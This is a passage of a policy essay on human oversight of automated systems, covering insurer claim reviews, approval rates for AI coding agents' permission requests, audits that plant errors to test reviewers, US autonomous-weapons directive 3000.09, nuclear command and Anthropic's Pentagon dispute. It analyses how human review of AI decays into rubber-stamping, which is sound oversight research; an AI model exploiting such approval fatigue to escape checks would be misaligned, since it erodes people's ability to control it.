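But a benchmark gives the software a complete and accurate case. In a hospital, someone may have typed the wrong weight or opened the wrong patient's file, or the patient may not want the treatment that the diagnosis points to. A doctor in the room can notice these things even if they are much worse than the software at diagnosing rare diseases. So the reviewer probably still has a job, though it differs from the one the law describes.

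### Approving an agent's requests

Programmers who use AI agents review the agents' proposals many times a day, and the software records each answer. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code requires the user's permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users approved 93% of these permission requests, and said that people who approve so many stop paying close attention.

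Users can also approve everything in advance. In Anthropic's data, new users did so in about 20% of their sessions, and people who had used the tool for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the median run lasted only about 45 seconds. These figures are nearly a year old, and agents can now do longer tasks, so people probably check the agents' work less often now.

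Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving individual steps to watching for trouble, which may well be better supervision and should not be treated simply as negligence. The 93% figure is also ambiguous, since most requests to run a test or edit a file are harmless and deserve approval.

If a law required a human to approve each thing an agent does, such as connecting to an outside computer, companies could comply fully. But reviewers would pay less attention to each approval as the number grew. A requirement that covered only a few serious actions, like deleting a customer's data, would be more likely to get a reviewer's attention. The legislature would then have to list those actions and update the list as agents learned to do more.

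### Green's objection

Ben Green made the general case against such rules in his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to overrule the software, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that the research gave little reason to expect people to provide the oversight that any of these policies relied on.

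Green thought the policies also did harm because they made it easier to adopt bad software. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official has the last word. If something goes wrong, the official gets the blame instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that sold it. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works before using it. The public would also have a chance to review and approve the plan.

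Green wrote about governments, but later experiments support his first point for doctors too. His second point fits Cigna well, since a doctor's name on the letter made a list-matching program's output look like a medical opinion. The evidence that oversight can't work is weaker, and Green's own proposal allows oversight that has passed a test, so the useful replies to him are about how to test oversight.

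Lawmakers could require that reviewers have enough time and real authority to disagree with the software. Colorado's new law addresses authority by requiring a reviewer who can override the software and doesn't default to it. A limit on cases per hour would be cruder but much easier to enforce, and would have stopped Cigna's practice at once. It would also bring back some of the expense of review that used to protect patients with small claims. However, it wouldn't ensure that doctors used the extra time to review the file.

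Another option is to audit how often reviewers overturn the software. Regulators wouldn't need new technology for this, because companies already track their reviewers' cases. Cigna, for example, sent its doctors a monthly spreadsheet of the cases they had cleared. But a low overturn rate would be as ambiguous here as under Colorado's law, and a company could make its rate look respectable by telling staff to overturn one case in twenty.

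Planting errors removes that ambiguity. Airport security agencies already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice, and the trial in Pakistan shows that researchers can plant errors in medical advice in much the same way. An insurer could slip 100 unjustified refusals into its doctors' queue each month and intercept them before any letter went out. The results would show that the review was worth something if the doctors caught 70, but not if they caught two. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and convincing ones could be quite hard to make for a system that is better than its reviewers. Even so, this looks like the most promising reply, because it measures what matters under the law. It would also supply the evidence that Green wanted agencies to produce.

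The last reply defends review while accepting that it may not improve accuracy. Patients may reasonably want someone who can explain a refusal, be questioned in court and lose a licence for misconduct, which software can't do. This is a good reason to have a named person, but only if that person had a real chance to decide. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer for each one. The other danger is that the person has to answer for a system somebody else designed, as the test operator did after Uber's fatal crash in Arizona.

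### How the reviewer's role has aged

The states' doctor-review rules weakened the most. They still applied to all of Cigna's refusals, but they no longer did what legislators wanted because refusing a claim now took almost no effort. The FDA exemption, by contrast, covers software that doctors might follow without checking, as long as the maker intended them to check, but excludes software that reads scans even if doctors check its output carefully.

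It is still clear who counts as a licensed doctor, but machine-written summaries have made it less clear what counts as "review." The meaning of "independently" is even less clear, because a doctor's reason for disagreeing with one AI system may come from another.

California needed a new statute to restate a duty its insurers arguably already had. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that Congress hasn't changed the FDA exemption in ten years and that the new guidance rests on the same text. But since 2019 the agency has published a draft and at least three final versions of its interpretation, two of them in the same month.

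Software has made the worst kind of rubber-stamping easier to prove. Cigna's records showed the average time per refusal to the nearest tenth of a second. The public saw those records only because reporters obtained them, and van Terheyden learned about the system after he received his bill. Such records are much less useful against a reviewer who spends a plausible ten minutes on each file but relies on a language model for the judgment.

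## Human judgment over the use of force

American military policy also relies on human judgment. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires any weapon that chooses its own targets to be designed so that the people who use it can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department adopted the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with that phrase unchanged.

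### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". Its glossary defines an operator as a person, so software can't become the operator the way Google's software became the driver.

The definition depends on who selects and attacks the target, and it names no algorithm or type of machine. A missile that compares radar signals with a stored list counts just as much as a drone with a neural network. The definition also covers some old weapons, such as a gun the US Navy has had since about 1980 that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use similar, equally broad definitions.

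A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank them and decide when to fire. The group has to be a particular one, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model.

Before a service formally develops an autonomous weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. A similar group must approve it again before troops use it. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask for instructions. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended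 targets requires a new review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and fire only at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

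The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons. As Lawfare points out, it doesn't ban any type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny. It binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA or the border agencies, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

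### Why the text lasted

Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, had its breakthrough in image recognition in the autumn of 2012, weeks before Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the directive. Language models that could hold a conversation came a decade later. The department nevertheless changed the directive very little. The definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is almost the same as the later one, which has "operator" instead of "human operator". A 2017 amendment only updated job titles and references.

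The 2023 version of the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, as Breaking Defense reported, but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. It added a flowchart, a working group to help the reviewers, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, and a limit on the area of an attack alongside the existing limit on its duration. It also requires extra testing for weapons that use AI. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Before the update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* also found no need for a broad rewrite. Its obvious example of an outdated passage was a reference to an under secretary whose post the department had since split in two.

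The policy lasted partly because of its definition. New software changed how well a weapon could recognise a tank, but reviewers could still ask whether a person or the weapon had selected it. The department could therefore add its new AI requirements to the duties and leave the criteria for senior review almost unchanged.

The word "appropriate" is ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the ambiguity of the 2012 text, and the phrase still had no clear definition in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would be hard to name a weapon that plainly fails the requirement. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department had thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to think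 the department was stockpiling them. Because the text is open to such different readings, it doesn't need much rewriting when technology changes.

According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review by 2019, seven years after the directive took effect. Its survival through at least the first half of its life is therefore weak evidence that its rules age well.

So the text has survived because the condition that triggers it is durable, the duty it sets is vague and it has had little practical testing. The duty hasn't become vaguer with age, since "appropriate" was just as vague in 2012. But the vagueness allows the duty to stay the same on paper while the person it relies on gets further from the decision to fire.

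### A swarm for an hour

The Pentagon wants many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo with plans for a new drone warfare headquarters that would reach initial capability by October 2027.

Suppose a commander sends 600 small drones into a valley for an hour. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in Ukraine, hitting a target with one small piloted drone typically takes three to six people. At that rate the swarm would need between 1,800 and 3,600 people, which is a strong reason to let software do most of their work, though how much it does depends on the commander's order.

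| The commander's order | Who picks each target | Treatment under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Hit these vehicles, which operators have marked one by one | Operators | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Hit that column of tanks | An operator picks the column, and software shares out the tanks | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Hit any tank of this model in the valley in the next hour | Software | Autonomous, senior review |
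| Keep the enemy out of the valley until tomorrow | Software, which also decides what counts as the enemy | Autonomous, and a new senior review if the earlier one covered only tanks |

The definition clearly separates the second order from the third, but the judgment requirement does not. In every case a trained commander has chosen the valley, the duration and the weapon, and could reasonably claim to have exercised judgment over the use of force. Under the third order, though, the last strike may come almost an hour after any human decision. By then the tank's crew may have surrendered, or a bus full of civilians may have stopped beside it.

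The limit on time and area doesn't prevent this, because it depends on how long the commander intends the attack to last, whether an hour or a day. The wording also requires only that weapons be "designed to allow" judgment. The services have to train operators to exercise it, but the swarm would comply with the design rule even if a commander launched it without much thought. The law of war would still apply to what the commander did.

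Requiring somebody to approve each strike may not ensure careful human judgment. If every drone found a target, a single supervisor would have six seconds for each one, and reviewers with far more time than that often defer to machines. A commander who has studied the valley for a week might well make a better decision than the supervisor, even though the commander decides earlier. Firing a long-range missile also means deciding well before the impact, but in that case somebody has chosen what the missile will hit.

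The directive's coverage is less certain for software that directs many weapons at once. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors, and helps units coordinate their drones. CSIS expects programs of this kind to soon choose targets and assign drones to them without an operator. It argues that the department still thinks of an autonomous weapon as the thing that explodes, and that the definition should also cover software that commands weapons. The words "select and engage" already describe what such a program would do, but "weapon system", which seemed the safest term in the definition in 2012, may not cover the program itself.

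If the program only recommends targets and an operator accepts them, the weapons remain semi-autonomous and need no senior review, however rarely the operator disagrees. This is probably the largest practical weakness in the review trigger, because a military can avoid the review by having a person accept each recommendation.

### "Meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter phrase than the American one. The British group Article 36 began promoting "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the term soon became central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

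Control seems to demand more than judgment does. A commander who releases a swarm that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but has no control for the next hour. A strict reading of the phrase would require a person to approve every target, which would rule out the last two orders in the table. A looser one would require only that a person understand what the weapon will attack, where and for how long, and be able to stop it. Crootof and Ard's observation that people differ wildly over the phrase applies here. An April 2026 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate, because it is vague and contentious, and proposes "mindful" instead, which doesn't look much easier to apply.

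Governments have held talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one large military power can hold up an agreement. The negotiators were meant to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. At the end of 2026, no binding international rule specific to autonomous weapons was in force.

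The disagreement is mostly about how much a human has to do. The Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch define autonomous weapons in much the same way, so governments could probably agree on which weapons a rule should cover long before they agreed on what it should require of people.

The US Senate has tried to make the American duty more specific instead of replacing it. According to the Arms Control Association, the Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. The draft also requires that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic it used to select targets. These requirements would add technical duties to a role-based trigger, and they are easier to inspect than judgment. In October the Center for American Progress'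 *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the bill.

### Nuclear weapons, and AI in general

Governments have found it much easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise is legally binding, but the Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

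This principle has a good chance of lasting. Identifiable people decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and they do so rarely, so there is no equivalent of the swarm's 600 targets, and a government gains little by saving on staff. But some wordings protect more than others. The American strategy covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order. The US–China statement covers only the decision, so it would be met even if a president had only a few minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI warning system. The Senate draft has a similar gap, since it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill to ban that.

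On November 30, 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, applied the same principle to AI in general. In a statement from his office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. New inventions are unlikely to make the principle of human control outdated. But negotiators will have to decide which humans must control which systems, and the UN talks have spent more than a decade on that question for weapons alone.

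### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought publicly over the company's limits on military AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26. Hegseth then declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

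Anthropic doesn't oppose autonomous weapons on principle but, like OpenAI, thinks AI isn't ready for them, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use what it buys within the law. Directive 3000.09 didn't settle the matter, because it allows autonomous weapons once officials have approved them, and the department can rewrite it. A contract clause would have bound the department in a way its own policy couldn't. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which would have made any clause difficult to apply.

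The department had designated the company under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a danger in itself.

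Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's arguments that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

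Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare was a role-based rule written into a contract. The department rejected it because of a dispute over who sets the rules, not because technology had overtaken it, so its failure is closer to a political repeal. President Trump extended the department's approach to other suppliers in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

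### How the judgment rule has aged

The definition of an autonomous weapon has aged well, since it covers neural networks without naming them. It is less clear whether it covers software that directs other weapons. The exclusion of cyber weapons was deliberate, so it isn't strictly a case of ageing, but it leaves out a kind of attack that AI agents can now carry out largely by themselves. The judgment requirement covers everything from a marked tank to a day-long swarm, so it gives little protection against a shift from one to the other.

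"Select and engage" still means what it did in 2012. The phrase is easiest to apply when either a person or a machine clearly chose the target, and harder when an operator accepts a ranked list of targets. "Appropriate" was already vague in 2012 and hasn't become less clear.

The directive needed one substantial revision in its first thirteen years, far fewer than the export limits on computers. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed schedule. The stated reason is the speed of change in AI. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that the update could radically change the American approach, and the memorandum also blames earlier administrations for slowing the military's adoption of AI. It would therefore be hard to attribute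 any new wording to technology alone.

Compliance is very difficult to check from outside. The department reviews its own weapons, and the wreckage of a strike doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Even a supplier may not know. Transformer cites a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's safeguards on its military contract couldn't confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. The Senate draft proposes records of how a weapon selected its targets and a register of failures and near misses, both of which would help. The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure the weapons work as expected, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
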